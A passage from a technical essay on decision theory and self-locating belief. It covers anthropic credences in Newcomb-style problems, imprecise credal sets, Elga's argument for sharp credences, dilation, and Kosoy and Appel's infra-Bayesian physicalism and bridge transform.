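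A causal agent with SIA's credence gets the wall case right, but it can settle on a poor policy elsewhere. Suppose the tickets pay out only if all ten instances buy. An instance that expects the others to decline will also decline, even if all ten would gain by buying at that price. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that the stable policies for such agents are exactly those that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. These always include the best policy, but they can also include policies that only a large, coordinated change would improve.

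### Newcomb's problem and the simulated chooser

The same pairing of causal reasoning with an anthropic credence offers a new answer to Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. Evidential decision theorists take only the opaque box, because people who do so usually find the million. Causal decision theorists take both, because the choice can no longer affect what is inside.

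But the predictor may have made its prediction by simulating the agent, and the agent may be that simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, set out the calculation. If the agent is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. With equal credence in each, one box is better by

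$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1{,}000{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 1{,}000 = 499{,}500$$

dollars, even for a causal agent.

When the predictor is less reliable, the answer depends on how the agent assigns its credence. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent with probability q and otherwise fills the box at random. At q = 0.5, which Cooper and colleagues consider, the predictor is right 75 per cent of the time. The problem resembles Sleeping Beauty, because the agent chooses twice if there is a simulation and once if there isn't. Judged in advance, taking one box is better whenever q exceeds 0.001. Under SIA, the agent's credence that it is the simulation is q/(1 + q), and a causal agent switches to one box also at q = 0.001. Under SSA, that credence is q/2, and the agent doesn't switch until q is almost 0.002.

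The approach can work when nothing literally simulates the agent. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Dorothea's payoff depends on her twin Theodora, who makes a similar choice twice. Their probabilities of cooperating are mathematically related as if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and usually followed the majority. Dorothea can therefore assign a credence of 1/7 to being herself and 6/7 to being one of the six simulations. In such cases, the credence is a way to reproduce the best policy. But if the predictor's behaviour jumps as the agent's probability of taking one box changes, no reasonable self-locating credence is guaranteed to make the best policy acceptable to a causal agent.

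In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) examines what the simulated agent must care about for the argument to work. The simulation presumably ends soon after the agent chooses, so it can't spend the money. If it cares only about itself, its choice makes no difference to it, and it should decide as if it were real. A causal agent then takes both boxes. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for a simulated person not to care about the real one, because the two think almost exactly alike and the simulated person is never sure of being simulated. He also argues that people who cared only about who they are at this very moment would have no reason to care about their own futures. These replies are more persuasive for people than for programs, because a programmer could write a G that values only the account of the machine it runs on.

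Neal also considers a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority. An agent then earns slightly more by taking both boxes very occasionally, since a single deviating simulation can't change the majority. Calculated from outside the situation, the best probability of taking one box is about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. An instance that gives a credence of 3/4 to being simulated arrives at the same probability. Neal doubts that ordinary human participants can be simulated perfectly, but he notes that a predictor could easily copy a program on a digital computer and run it in an identical artificial environment. He leaves open whether the correct choice for such a program is the same as for a person.

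When the predictor relies on statistics instead, Neal recommends taking both boxes. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians where the predictor is right 80 per cent of the time because people with similar backgrounds tend to choose alike. An agent choosing a policy might agree, since its own rule can't change data the predictor has already collected. But if the data come from agents running the same program, the rule determines the data too.

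### Choices that occur only inside a prediction

The two approaches differ more clearly when the boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor works out what G would do on seeing the large box empty. It puts $1,000,000 in that box if G would leave the $1,000 behind, and nothing if G would take it. The real G then sees the contents of both boxes and chooses.

| G's rule on seeing an empty large box | What the real G sees | What it can take |
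|---|---|---|
| Take the $1,000 | An empty box | $1,000 |
| Leave the $1,000 | A full box | $1,001,000 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 when G sees an empty box and take everything when it sees a full one. If the predictor is perfect, the real G never sees an empty box under this policy. Only a simulation of G does, and if the predictor instead proves what G would do by studying its code, nothing runs G on that input. G's output for that input still determines whether the real G becomes rich.

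Counterfactual mugging has the same structure. After tails, nothing in Dai's program asks S what it would do after heads, except the predictor.

The simulation argument doesn't apply to a prediction made by proof, because the predictor then never simulates G. An instance that sees an empty box could correctly conclude that it is real and take the $1,000. But if G reasons this way, it makes that conclusion true, because the predictor leaves the box empty for exactly such agents. A rule that includes the inference from "I am reasoning" to "something runs me" therefore costs G a million dollars.

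If the predictor errs 1 per cent of the time, the better policy has a cost, because a G that leaves the $1,000 will occasionally face a real empty box and get nothing. That G still averages $990,990, compared with $11,000 for a G that takes the $1,000.

### What G should believe

Critics object that G can follow a rule for buying tickets without learning whether the coin fell tails. Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that there is no uniquely rational answer for the rule to leave out, because purely self-locating credences only encode practical goals. Even when beliefs are scored for accuracy, the best credence depends on whether the scores are totalled or averaged. Suppose every instance of G reports a credence in tails and receives a penalty equal to the square of its error. G minimises the expected total penalty by reporting 10/11, and the expected average per instance by reporting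 1/2. Briggs derives the general result that totalling favours thirders and averaging favours halfers.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* replies that SIA and some versions of SSA have their own epistemic justification, so nobody has to abandon them just because they combine badly with a decision theory. This is a fair point about belief. G could believe that tails has a probability of 10/11 and still follow the policy that its programmer would choose. But that credence would then not affect the price of a ticket, even though prices are the usual way to measure credence.

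Another worry is that someone who went through many rounds of copying would remember how often each outcome occurred, and it would be odd if they learned nothing from this. *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* describes how an updateless agent could behave as though it did learn. In each round, the agent has a 1 in 11 chance of becoming 100 copies and otherwise stays as it is. It chooses between a dollar for each copy if the copying happens and a dollar if it doesn't. Under SIA, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of copying, and under SSA they are 10 to 1 against. Everyone keeps their memories and plays the next round.

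Suppose the agent's values always give equal weight to each copy's probability under SSA and its probability under SIA. But a copy that remembers five rounds with copying and three without knows that its choice mostly affects descendants with a high SIA weight and a low SSA weight. Each round shifts the ratio by a factor of 10, so the two extra rounds with copying make SIA count 100 times as much as SSA in the copy's decision, and it bets on copying. A copy that remembers mostly rounds without copying bets the other way, so each behaves as though its experience had confirmed one of the two rules.

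The result shows that an updateless agent need not act on the same mixture of rules forever, but it doesn't settle which rule is true. In the end most copies will favour SIA, while most of the original agents will have descendants who mostly favour SSA. What the agent learns depends on the values it started with. A commenter adds that the programmer could choose other weights that make the agent appear to "learn" by a rule that violates Bayes' theorem.

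### False memories and the choice of prior

In Dai's theory, X includes all of the agent's memories, and the agent has to consider every place where S receives X. Some of those memories may be false. Suppose that, however the coin lands, a prankster feeds the same inputs to G on 90 extra machines, where tickets cost the usual price but never pay out. If G adds up the winnings of all instances, it should now buy only when

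$$10(1-x) - 90x - 91x > 0$$

and its highest price falls from 0.91 to 10/191, about 0.05. Anyone with enough computers could influence G's behaviour in this way.

A defender can reply that the drop is correct if the losses on those machines matter, because the instances there can't tell that their memories are false. If the losses don't matter, G's utility function should ignore them. Infra-Bayesian physicalism instead considers only runs with genuine memories. But an agent that counts false-memory runs has to estimate how many there are before it looks at any evidence, which raises a further objection about its prior.

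UDT requires a prior, which assigns a probability to every way the world might be and is fixed before any observation. Dai suggested that the prior should cover every mathematical structure by default. An agent with a poor prior may keep giving up real money to benefit worlds that its evidence has nearly ruled out. It is also unclear how much the agent should know when it fixes its prior. A coin that landed heads could have landed tails, so paying in counterfactual mugging makes sense as a policy. If the predictor uses the parity of a distant digit of π instead of a coin, a programmer who has already calculated the digit has no reason to make the agent pay, but one who hasn't might want it to.

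A comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* gives a reason to expect updateless agents anyway. An agent that foresees its later self updating, and then acting against its present preferences, has an incentive to modify itself to prevent this. Most agents might therefore descend from ones that made the change. But the agent would modify itself using the beliefs it has at the time, so it would commit to paying after future coin tosses but gain nothing by paying after a toss whose result it already knew.

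## Imprecise credence about one's own location

The rules for self-location gave G very different credences in being the robot, such as 0.55 under SSA, 0.18 under SIA and 0.64 under one version of UDASSA. Nothing in G's inputs favours any of these figures over the others. Some philosophers conclude that G should not have an exact credence about which run it is.

### Credal sets and worst-case choice

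A credal set represents a belief by several probability distributions at once. The lower probability of an event A is the smallest probability that any distribution p in the set C gives it, and the upper probability is the largest:

$$\underline{P}(A) = \min_{p \in C} p(A), \qquad \overline{P}(A) = \max_{p \in C} p(A) = 1 - \underline{P}(\text{not } A)$$

*The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2014) borrows the philosopher James Joyce's comparison of the set of credence functions to a committee whose members all have exact credences but disagree with one another. When evidence arrives, each member updates by Bayes' rule. The committee as a whole has an opinion only where its members agree.

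A divided committee may still have to act. Under the worst-case rule, it picks the action a whose lowest expected utility is highest:

$$\max_a \; \min_{p \in C} \; E_p[U(a)]$$

Wyeth and Hutter's agent in effect follows this rule when it treats AIXI's missing probability as ignorance. Joyce's own rule is more permissive. It requires an agent to prefer one action to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every member of the committee.

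### Risk and ignorance

Weatherson uses credal sets to attack Elga's principle that indistinguishable positions in one world deserve equal credence. He draws on the distinction between risk and uncertainty made by the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player faces risk, because she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century is a matter of uncertainty, or ignorance of the odds, because nobody has comparable grounds for an exact probability. Weatherson thinks that we start in ignorance and need evidence to turn it into risk.

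In the ten-run example, the toss is a risk because G knows the coin is fair. But no coin or wheel assigned G to a machine, so on Weatherson's view G does not know the odds that it is the robot if the coin landed tails.

He still wants agents to treat indistinguishable positions alike. If there are two, the agent should have the same range of credences for both, which could be 0.4 to 0.6, or even 0 to 1. If there are more, he requires that swapping the positions in any way turns each distribution in the set into a member of the set. For example, G's set could contain ten distributions, each of which gives 0.91 to a different run and 0.01 to each of the other nine. G's credence in being the robot then has a lower value of 0.01 and an upper value of 0.91, as does its credence in being any other run.

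Weatherson also argues that equal credence causes trouble when there could be infinitely many duplicates. In one of his stories, Dr. Evil makes endless copies of Morgan and writes a serial number, starting from 0, on each copy's left leg. He wipes every copy's memory every fifty years, forever, and records the number of wipes on the right leg. Morgan can't see either number and wonders whether the left is at least as large as the right. If she learned that the left number was 57, only 58 values of the right number would make the answer yes and infinitely many would make it no, so equal credence would make her certain of no. If she learned instead that the right number was 68, the same reasoning would make her certain of yes. She knows in advance that her answer will depend only on which leg she looks at, not on the number she finds there.

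With a credal set, learning that the left number was 57 could leave her with a credence between 0 and some limit below 1, and larger numbers would raise the limit. She would then not foresee becoming certain. Weatherson admits that a defender of equal credence can avoid this objection by giving up a standard rule for adding infinitely many probabilities. G has at most ten runs, so only the objection about risk and ignorance applies to it.

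### Neutral evidence

Norton (2010), in *Cosmic Confusions*, argues that a uniform distribution represents a lack of evidence for a claim as if it were evidence against it. Probabilities must sum to 1, so spreading them evenly over many possibilities makes each one look improbable. Benétreau-Dupin gives an example. He has no idea whether *The Tempest* contains exactly 16,633 words, and if 20,000 totals are plausible, a uniform distribution gives this one a probability of 1/20,000. He would also give a very low probability to Shakespeare having written the screenplay of the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*. He would be astonished to learn that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay, but not that the play has 16,633 words.

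Adding up such small probabilities produces what Norton calls the "inductive disjunctive fallacy". Someone with no evidence about many possibilities gives each the same small probability, then concludes that one of a large group of them is very likely true. Norton thinks Bostrom's simulation argument relies on this fallacy. G would make the same mistake if it concluded that after tails it is probably a simulator because nine of its ten equal shares belong to simulators. Norton compares this to drawing the ace of hearts, which has a probability of 1/52 once somebody has shuffled the deck and dealt a card. The existence of 52 cards isn't enough to justify that number. He thinks SSA stipulates such probabilities without anything like a shuffle to justify them.

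Norton's alternative is to give every claim on which the evidence is completely neutral the same value, I, which doesn't grow when claims are combined with "or". Benétreau-Dupin thinks credal sets can achieve most of this without abandoning Bayes' rule. His credal set is neutral about a claim if, for every distribution in it that gives the claim some probability, another gives the same probability to the claim's negation. Norton objects that this imitates a different logic with sets of ordinary probabilities. In a later book chapter, *Why Not Bayes*, he calls such sets inadequate where they fail to capture neutral support and superfluous where they succeed, although he accepts them where background facts justify them. For an agent that has to act, credal sets have the advantage that each distribution yields an expected value, whereas Norton's I doesn't determine what G should pay for a ticket.

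Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, applies credal sets to a version of the doomsday argument by the physicist Richard Gott. Suppose you are the r-th human, and N humans will ever live. If you give equal credence to every birth rank up to N, and your prior for N is proportional to 1/N, you should be 95 per cent confident that N is at most 20r. Benétreau-Dupin replaces this prior with a set of priors proportional to 1/N^γ, for every γ above 1, and says that the limit on N becomes infinite as γ approaches 1. This is a mistake, because the limit under each of these priors is

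$$20^{1/\gamma}\, r$$

which is always below 20r. His conclusion does hold for a wider set. If a prior is flat up to some maximum M, the limit is r(M/r)^0.95, which grows without bound as M grows. Even so, his solution leaves equal credence among birth ranks in place and makes only the prior for N imprecise. G has the opposite problem, since it knows the odds that there are one or ten runs but not the odds of being any particular one.

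Complete ignorance also prevents learning. Suppose that after tails a light comes on that is 1,000 times as likely to come on in the robot as in a simulator. If G's credence in being the robot spans 0 to 1, it still does after the light comes on, because the evidence can't move committee members who were already certain. If it spans 0.01 to 0.91, the light raises the range to between 0.91 and 0.9999. Statisticians therefore prefer what Benétreau-Dupin calls near-ignorance, which excludes the most extreme distributions. But G's evidence doesn't determine which distributions are too extreme, so choosing which to exclude brings back some of the arbitrariness that credal sets were meant to avoid.

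### Sleeping Beauty and the ten runs

Elga's argument for 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty assumes that, given tails, Monday and Tuesday are equally credible. Someone who rejects this assumption but accepts the rest of the argument can let q, the credence in Monday given tails, take any value from 0 to 1. Beauty's credence in heads is then

$$\frac{q}{1+q}$$

which spans 0 to 1/2. It equals Elga's 1/3 when q is 1/2, and reaches Lewis's 1/2 only when q is 1. Defenders of this answer say that Beauty's evidence is too incomplete to justify anything more exact.

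Weatherson cites a point in its favour from the philosopher Bradley Monton. According to a principle of Bas van Fraassen's, an agent's present credence should lie within the range of credences it expects to have later. Beauty's Sunday credence of 1/2 lies in the range from 0 to 1/2, whereas a sharp 1/3 on waking would violate the principle. *Why Credences Cannot Be Imprecise* accepts that imprecise credence looks like a good explanation of Beauty's case, but argues that the range should be read as a set of possible precise credences. On that reading, Beauty could have a precise credence and be unsure which one is right.

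Let q be G's credence that it is the robot, given tails. The results depend on when G's credence in tails is 1/2. This credence is 1/2 at the start under SSA, but under SIA it becomes 1/2 only after G learns that it is the robot.

| G's credence in | Tails is 1/2 at the outset | Tails is 1/2 once G learns it is the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Tails | 0.50 | 0.50 to 1 |
| Being the robot | 0.50 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
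| Being the robot, after learning tails | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Tails, after learning that it is the robot | 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 |

With q set to 0.1, the middle column shows SSA's figures and the right column shows SIA's. With a credal set, G therefore doesn't have to choose q, but it still has to decide how the coin's known odds constrain its beliefs.

Suppose the initial probability of tails is 1/2, and each instance can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the buyer is the robot. A self-interested instance that follows the worst-case rule will pay at most 0.50 for a ticket and will sell one only for 1 or more. Under indifference, both prices would be 0.55. If the instance following the worst-case rule learns that the coin landed tails, it will pay nothing for a ticket but will still demand 1 to sell one.

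After tails, that caution forgoes a combined gain of 0.90. If all ten instances bought at a price of 0.01, the robot would gain 0.99 and the simulators would lose 0.09 between them. A programmer who adds up the winnings would let G pay up to 0.10. The programmer can justify this price without a shuffle, because all ten instances buy and exactly one wins. Ignorance about location affects the price only if each instance cares about its own account.

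### Elga's argument for sharp credences

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that perfectly rational agents always have exact credences, because otherwise they can turn down free money. In his example, an agent is offered two bets on a proposition H, one after the other. Here H can be "I am the robot", and G already knows that the coin fell tails.

| | If H is true | If H is false |
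|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose 10 | Win 15 |
| Bet B | Win 15 | Lose 10 |
| Both bets | Win 5 | Win 5 |

The agent cares only about money, knows it will be offered both bets and learns nothing about H between the offers. Elga thinks rejecting both would be irrational, since accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. An agent with an exact credence always finds at least one of the bets attractive. But if G's credence in H spans 0 to 1, each bet has a negative expected value under some of the credence functions in G's committee, so Joyce's rule permits G to reject both.

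Elga considers several ways to prevent this. One is for the agent to bet according to the midpoint of its range, but he objects that this brings back the exact betting odds that imprecise credence was supposed to avoid. The midpoint rule is even worse for G. After tails, its credence in being any particular one of the ten runs ranges from 0 to 1, with a midpoint of 0.5. It would therefore pay 0.49 for each of ten tickets, one for each run, and lose 3.90 for certain because only one ticket could pay out.

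Another proposal is that rejecting Bet A narrows the agent's credence that it is the robot to the values that would justify the rejection, here 0.6 or more, so the agent would then accept Bet B. Elga replies that choosing to wear a rain poncho is no evidence that it will rain. Rejecting a bet is likewise no evidence of being the robot, yet under this proposal all ten instances would become more confident that they were the robot.

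The agent could instead plan to accept Bet B if it rejects Bet A. Elga objects that once the agent has rejected A, its choice about B has the same monetary consequences as if nobody had offered A. An agent that cares only about money therefore has no reason to treat B differently in the two cases. He makes the same objection to a rule that assesses whole sequences of choices.

Some defenders of imprecise credence accept that an agent may reject both bets. Isaac Levi, whom Elga quotes, sees no obligation to use the same distribution for both decisions. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, says Elga's argument fails if imprecise credence is a form of vagueness, like that of the word "tall". Schoenfield (2012) also denies that an agent's beliefs should match a single exact probability function. Elga limits his conclusion to perfectly rational agents and allows that imprecise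 credences might guide less ideal ones. He also does not claim that evidence always supports a unique exact credence.

Under the worst-case rule, an agent that looks ahead accepts both bets, though Elga lists the rule among those that can permit rejecting both. If G assesses each bet in isolation, it rejects both, since either could lose 10. But G knows that Bet B is coming. If it accepts A, it will also accept B, because adding B replaces a possible loss of 10 with a certain gain of 5. Rejecting A would lead it to reject B as well and gain nothing, so it accepts A.

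### When evidence makes credence less precise

Looking ahead is less effective when new evidence makes an exact credence imprecise, which philosophers call dilation. In Weatherson's example, Mack rolls a fair die to choose which of six horses to back. Jane knows this, so her credence that the die landed on 2 is exactly 1/6. She knows nothing about the horses, so her credence that horse 2 won is imprecise and may span 0 to 1. Then she learns that Mack's horse won. She now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won, so her credence about the die becomes as imprecise as her credence about the horse.

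Weatherson uses imprecise credences against Elga's argument about Al and his duplicate. Elga says that the person who wakes should keep a credence of 0.10 in heads if he learns that either the coin fell heads and he is Al, or it fell tails and he is the duplicate. But the person's new credence in heads depends on his earlier credence that he is Al, and if that spans 0 to 1, so does the new one. Weatherson says that having no reason to move a credence up or down is not a reason to leave it where it is.

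Dilation can also be predictable. Suppose G knows that the original coin fell tails, and the experimenter tosses a second fair coin. Each machine's screen will show "same" if the second coin fell heads and the machine is the robot, or if the second coin fell tails and the machine is a simulator. Otherwise it will show "different". Before looking, G's credence that the second coin fell heads is exactly 1/2. If its credence in being the robot is q, its credence in heads becomes q after "same" and 1 − q after "different". If q spans 0 to 1, so does the new credence, whatever the screen shows.

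A cautious G would buy a ticket on heads for 0.49 before looking at the screen, then sell it for 0.01 afterwards because its worst-case value would have fallen to 0, losing 0.48 for certain. If G planned ahead, it would avoid this loss by either not buying the ticket or paying to keep the screen dark. Either way, free information would make G worse off by its own standards.

Benétreau-Dupin acknowledges that dilation is a common objection to imprecise credence, but thinks it should count in favour of imprecise credence that it can avoid unjustified conclusions in puzzles like the doomsday argument. Choosing a policy in advance addresses dilation more directly. The policy of buying the ticket and keeping it whatever the screen shows has an expected gain of 0.01 for every value of q. If G applies the worst-case rule to whole policies, it can therefore buy the ticket and ignore the screen.

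Ignoring the screen still has a cost. Suppose each instance holds a ticket and can sell it for 0.50 after looking. Keeping the ticket is worth 0.50. Selling after "same" and keeping after "different" is worth 0.75 − 0.5q, which could be as low as 0.25, so the cautious G does not use this policy. But the policy earns an average of 0.70 over the ten instances, because nine of them make the better choice by following the screen and only the robot makes the worse one.

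## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the bridge transform

Imprecise credence can also express ignorance about mathematics. Before anyone runs a program, an agent may have no good reason to give one possible output a higher probability than another. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) uses credal sets to represent this ignorance. An IBP agent forms a joint belief about what programs output and what the physical world is like, then uses the connections between the two to work out which programs the world runs. It does this without ever asking which of several identical instances it is.

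### Beliefs about computations and physics

The theory begins with a finite list of programs. A computational universe assigns an output to every program on the list. If the list contains only P and Q, and each outputs 0 or 1, there are four computational universes: 00, 01, 10 and 11, with P's output written first. Only one is mathematically correct, but an agent that hasn't done the calculations may have to consider all four. Even programs that never halt get an output. Kosoy told Filan that this does no harm, since the agent will never have evidence about that output.

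Let Γ be the set of computational universes and Φ the set of physical states, each of which is a whole history of the physical world. Each hypothesis can use its own Φ, so one may describe the world as particles and another as fields. A hypothesis doesn't need a bridge rule linking physics to the agent's camera, but it must include a belief about how computations relate to physical states. For example, a hypothesis in which an office computer prints P's output pairs universes 10 and 11 with a page that shows a 1, and 00 and 01 with a page that shows a 0.

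A hypothesis Θ is a set of contributions over pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. A contribution is like a probability distribution, except that its values may sum to less than 1, as in a semimeasure. The set contains every mixture of its members and every contribution smaller than one of its members. The agent applies the worst-case rule to losses instead of utilities, so it chooses the policy whose highest expected loss is lowest.

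The manifest facts are what the physical state reveals about the outputs of programs. Kosoy and Appel represent them by α, the subset of Γ containing the computational universes consistent with the physical state. If P outputs 1 and the page shows it, while nothing in the world depends on Q, then α = {10, 11}. If the world reveals both outputs, α contains only the correct computational universe. A physical state can also reveal how two outputs are related without revealing either one. Suppose a bell rings when P and Q agree, and nothing else depends on them. If the bell rings, α = {00, 11}.

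### From beliefs to manifest facts

The bridge transform derives the manifest facts from Θ. It returns a set of contributions θ over triples (y, α, x). To state which ones, take any function s that sends each computational universe to a computational universe, and define

$$\theta_s(y', x) = \sum_{\alpha \,\ni\, y'} \;\; \sum_{y \,:\, s(y) = y'} \theta(y, \alpha, x)$$

This formula takes the weight that θ puts on each triple, replaces y with s(y), discards the weight if s(y) is not in α, and then ignores α. The bridge transform is

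$$\mathrm{Br}(\Theta) = \{\theta \;:\; y \in \alpha \text{ wherever } \theta(y,\alpha,x) > 0, \text{ and } \theta_s \in \Theta \text{ for every } s\}$$

The condition that y is in α means that the physical state never rules out the correct computational universe. The condition on θₛ means that if α contains both y and y′, replacing y with y′ and leaving the physical world unchanged gives something that Θ still allows. If Θ did not allow it, the physical state would be evidence against y′, and y′ would not belong in α.

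Informally, as Kosoy told Filan, the universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program's output been different. Chalmers's standard depends on what a machine would have done with other inputs. The bridge transform instead keeps the input fixed and varies the program's output, even though a different output on that input may be mathematically impossible.

The change resolves several earlier disputes about implementation. A rock does not run G just because someone pairs its temperatures with G's states, since the temperatures would be the same whatever G's output was. A circuit that plays no part in a run doesn't matter, and neither do the metal strips in Maudlin's Olympia. A working computer that formed by accident still runs programs. A recording of G also makes G's output manifest, because a different output would have left a different recording.

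The drawback is that the notion of running a program becomes very broad. In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Ogren says that if the world is consistent with more than one result for 7 × 9, nobody can have entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator or arranged 63 items in a 7-by-9 grid. Similarly, a slip of paper with G's answer on it makes that answer manifest, with or without the steps that led to it. An agent that cares about the steps has to include programs for them in its list.

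Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties. For example, replacing the physical states with the manifest facts and applying the transform again yields the same manifest facts. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later application of the theory, questions whether s should range over all functions from Γ to Γ. Each member of Γ is a list of separate outputs, and an arbitrary function can scramble the outputs of unrelated programs.

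### One program and one lamp

Suppose there is only one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the physical state is the colour of a lamp. The agent has no credence about the output. It believes that an output of 0 makes the lamp red with probability 0.8 and green with probability 0.2, while an output of 1 makes it red with probability 0.3 and green with probability 0.7. The world runs the program if α is {0} or {1}, but not if α is {0, 1}.

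To find how much weight "not run" can have, let u(red) and u(green) be the weights on triples where α is {0, 1}. If s sends everything to 0, all of this weight must fit within the lamp's probabilities for an output of 0, so u(red) is at most 0.8 and u(green) is at most 0.2. If s sends everything to 1, the limits are 0.3 and 0.7. Both pairs of limits must hold.

| | Red | Green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
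| Probability if the output is 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Probability if the output is 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Most weight that "not run" can have | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The upper probability that the world doesn't run the program is therefore 0.5. Kosoy and Appel prove that in any case with one program and two outputs, this upper probability is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, here

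$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|0.8 - 0.3| + |0.2 - 0.7|\big) = 0.5$$

A device could produce these numbers by ignoring the program half the time and, in those cases, making the lamp red with probability 0.6. The other half of the time, it would run the program and show red for 0 and green for 1. The upper probability of "not run" would be 1 if the two distributions were identical and 0 if they didn't overlap at all.

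The size of the physical difference doesn't matter. If an output of 1 moves a needle by a billionth of a millimetre, and the hypothesis describes needle positions finely enough, the distributions don't overlap and the program certainly runs. If the needle doesn't move at all, nothing shows that the program runs. Kosoy and Appel note that the answer can therefore change abruptly in the limit when Φ is continuous. Their published definitions avoid this by covering only finite sets.

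The agent must be uncertain about the output. If it is certain that the output is 0, Θ gives no weight to an output of 1. Then α can't contain 1, because a function that sent 0 to 1 would move the weight on that triple to an output of 1, which Θ rules out. That leaves only α = {0}, so the program counts as run even if the lamp has nothing to do with it. The same is true of any program whose output the agent already knows, such as one that computes 2 + 2.

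A sharp credence of 1/2 in each output has nearly the same effect. The transform then lets a contribution put weight on "not run" only if the contribution is missing at least that much probability, so any contribution that sums to 1 puts all its weight on the program running. An agent can therefore meaningfully ask whether the world runs a program only if its belief about the program's output is imprecise.

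Mixing hypotheses can also make a running program seem not to run. Suppose that either the lamp is red exactly when the output is 0, or its wires are crossed and it is red exactly when the output is 1. Either hypothesis alone implies that the program runs. If the agent averages them with equal weights and its physical states include only the lamp, red and green are equally likely whatever the output is, so the program seems not to run. If the states also include the wiring, the average still implies that the program runs. Kosoy and Appel apply the transform to each hypothesis separately and average the results, which gives the same answer as treating the hypotheses as having no physical states in common.

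### How the agent finds itself

An IBP agent puts its own source code on the list of programs. It can get a copy of the code by quining, a standard way for a program to reproduce its own text. The code takes a history of past actions and observations as input and returns the next action, so the list has one program for each possible history. The agent finds itself by working out which histories the world runs its code on.

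Kosoy explained this to Filan with the example of an agent checking whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent supposes first that its code raises its left hand on seeing red, then that its code raises its right hand. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

Suppose the only other possibility is a green room, and let LR be the policy of raising the left hand in the red room and the right hand in the green room. If LR correctly describes the agent, the manifest facts are as follows.

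| What the world contains | α | What the hypothesis predicts |
|---|---|---|
| An instance in a red room | {LL, LR} | The agent sees red |
| An instance in a green room | {LR, RR} | The agent sees green |
| One instance in each room | {LR} | The agent sees red and sees green |
| No instance | {LL, LR, RL, RR} | The agent sees nothing |

No row of the table needs a rule for picking out one instance as the agent, and one row covers a world with no instances, which AIXI could not represent. However, Kosoy and Appel point out that if a world runs the agent on nearly every history, the agent's policy hardly affects the loss there, so that world has little influence on what the agent chooses.

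The loss function L(y, α) depends only on what programs output and which of those outputs are manifest, so an IBP agent can't prefer one physical substrate to another. Kosoy accepted in the interview that such an agent can't distinguish a quantum world that simulates a classical one from a classical world that simulates a quantum one. It also can't distinguish a robot from a simulator by substrate. "I am the robot" isn't a claim about any program's output, so when ten instances receive the same inputs, the agent has no such proposition to assign a credence to.

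### Genuine and false memories

To evaluate a policy π, the agent supposes that its code follows π and looks at the worst case:

$$L(\pi) = \max_\theta \; E_\theta[L(y, \alpha)]$$

Here θ ranges over the members of the bridge transform whose pairs (y, α) are all compatible with π. Kosoy and Appel consider two definitions of "compatible". Under the naive definition, which resembles updateless decision theory, the agent's code must follow π on every history, including invented histories fed to the code.

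Their objection is that an agent can't learn if it takes responsibility for what it does with false memories. Suppose someone starts G with a record of nine days that never happened. On the naive definition, G's policy has to do well there too, so G can't rely on its records even when they are accurate. On the alternative definition, which Kosoy and Appel call fair, π binds the code on a history only if two conditions hold:

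1. The world runs the code at every earlier point in the history, and the code takes the action that the history records there.
2. Any results that the history reports from the agent's own computer are correct.

If either condition fails, the agent treats what its code does as part of the outside world. Kosoy told Filan that the continuity is logical, so a history that resumes where it stopped, as after sleep, counts as continuous however long the gap. A history also fails the test if it shows the agent doing something it would never do.

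This test offers limited protection because it applies to histories. The prankster who ran G on 90 extra machines fed them the same inputs the robot received. If the robot's memories are genuine, the history passes the test, and G's policy determines what all 91 machines do. The fair definition excludes false memories only when no genuine run has the same ones. A selfish G can ignore the extra machines if their histories match the robot's, but a G that cares about losses on those machines has to estimate how many there are.

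Kosoy and Appel call the fair definition tentative. They had only one result to support it, that compatibility with π depends only on what π does on histories π could produce.

### Agreement with the Cartesian answer

A theory that doesn't assume a boundary between agent and environment should still give the usual answers when such a boundary exists. To check this, Kosoy and Appel translate an ordinary environment into their terms. Each computational universe is a possible policy of the agent, and each physical state is a complete sequence of actions and observations. The agent is completely ignorant of its own policy, and the environment determines the probability of each sequence given a policy.

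An environment is causal if it responds only to the actions the agent actually takes. For these environments, Kosoy and Appel prove that the worst-case manifest facts reveal the agent's outputs on exactly the histories that occur. If the agent sees a red room and raises its left hand, α contains every policy that raises the left hand in a red room, whatever it does in a green room. They then prove that each policy has the same expected loss as it would for a Cartesian agent. The result extends to agents that can run other programs on a computer, provided those programs' outputs are independent of the agent's policy.

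The match no longer holds when the environment depends on what the agent would do in situations that don't arise. Suppose a predictor runs G on an invented history in which G has just won a prize, then gives the real G nothing. A Cartesian agent counts only the real outcome, but a selfish IBP agent counts the prize as something it experiences, because the world runs its code on that history. The IBP agent also expects to experience any simulation of itself that it starts on its own computer. Kosoy and Appel regard this as an artefact that agents with less selfish loss functions should be able to avoid.

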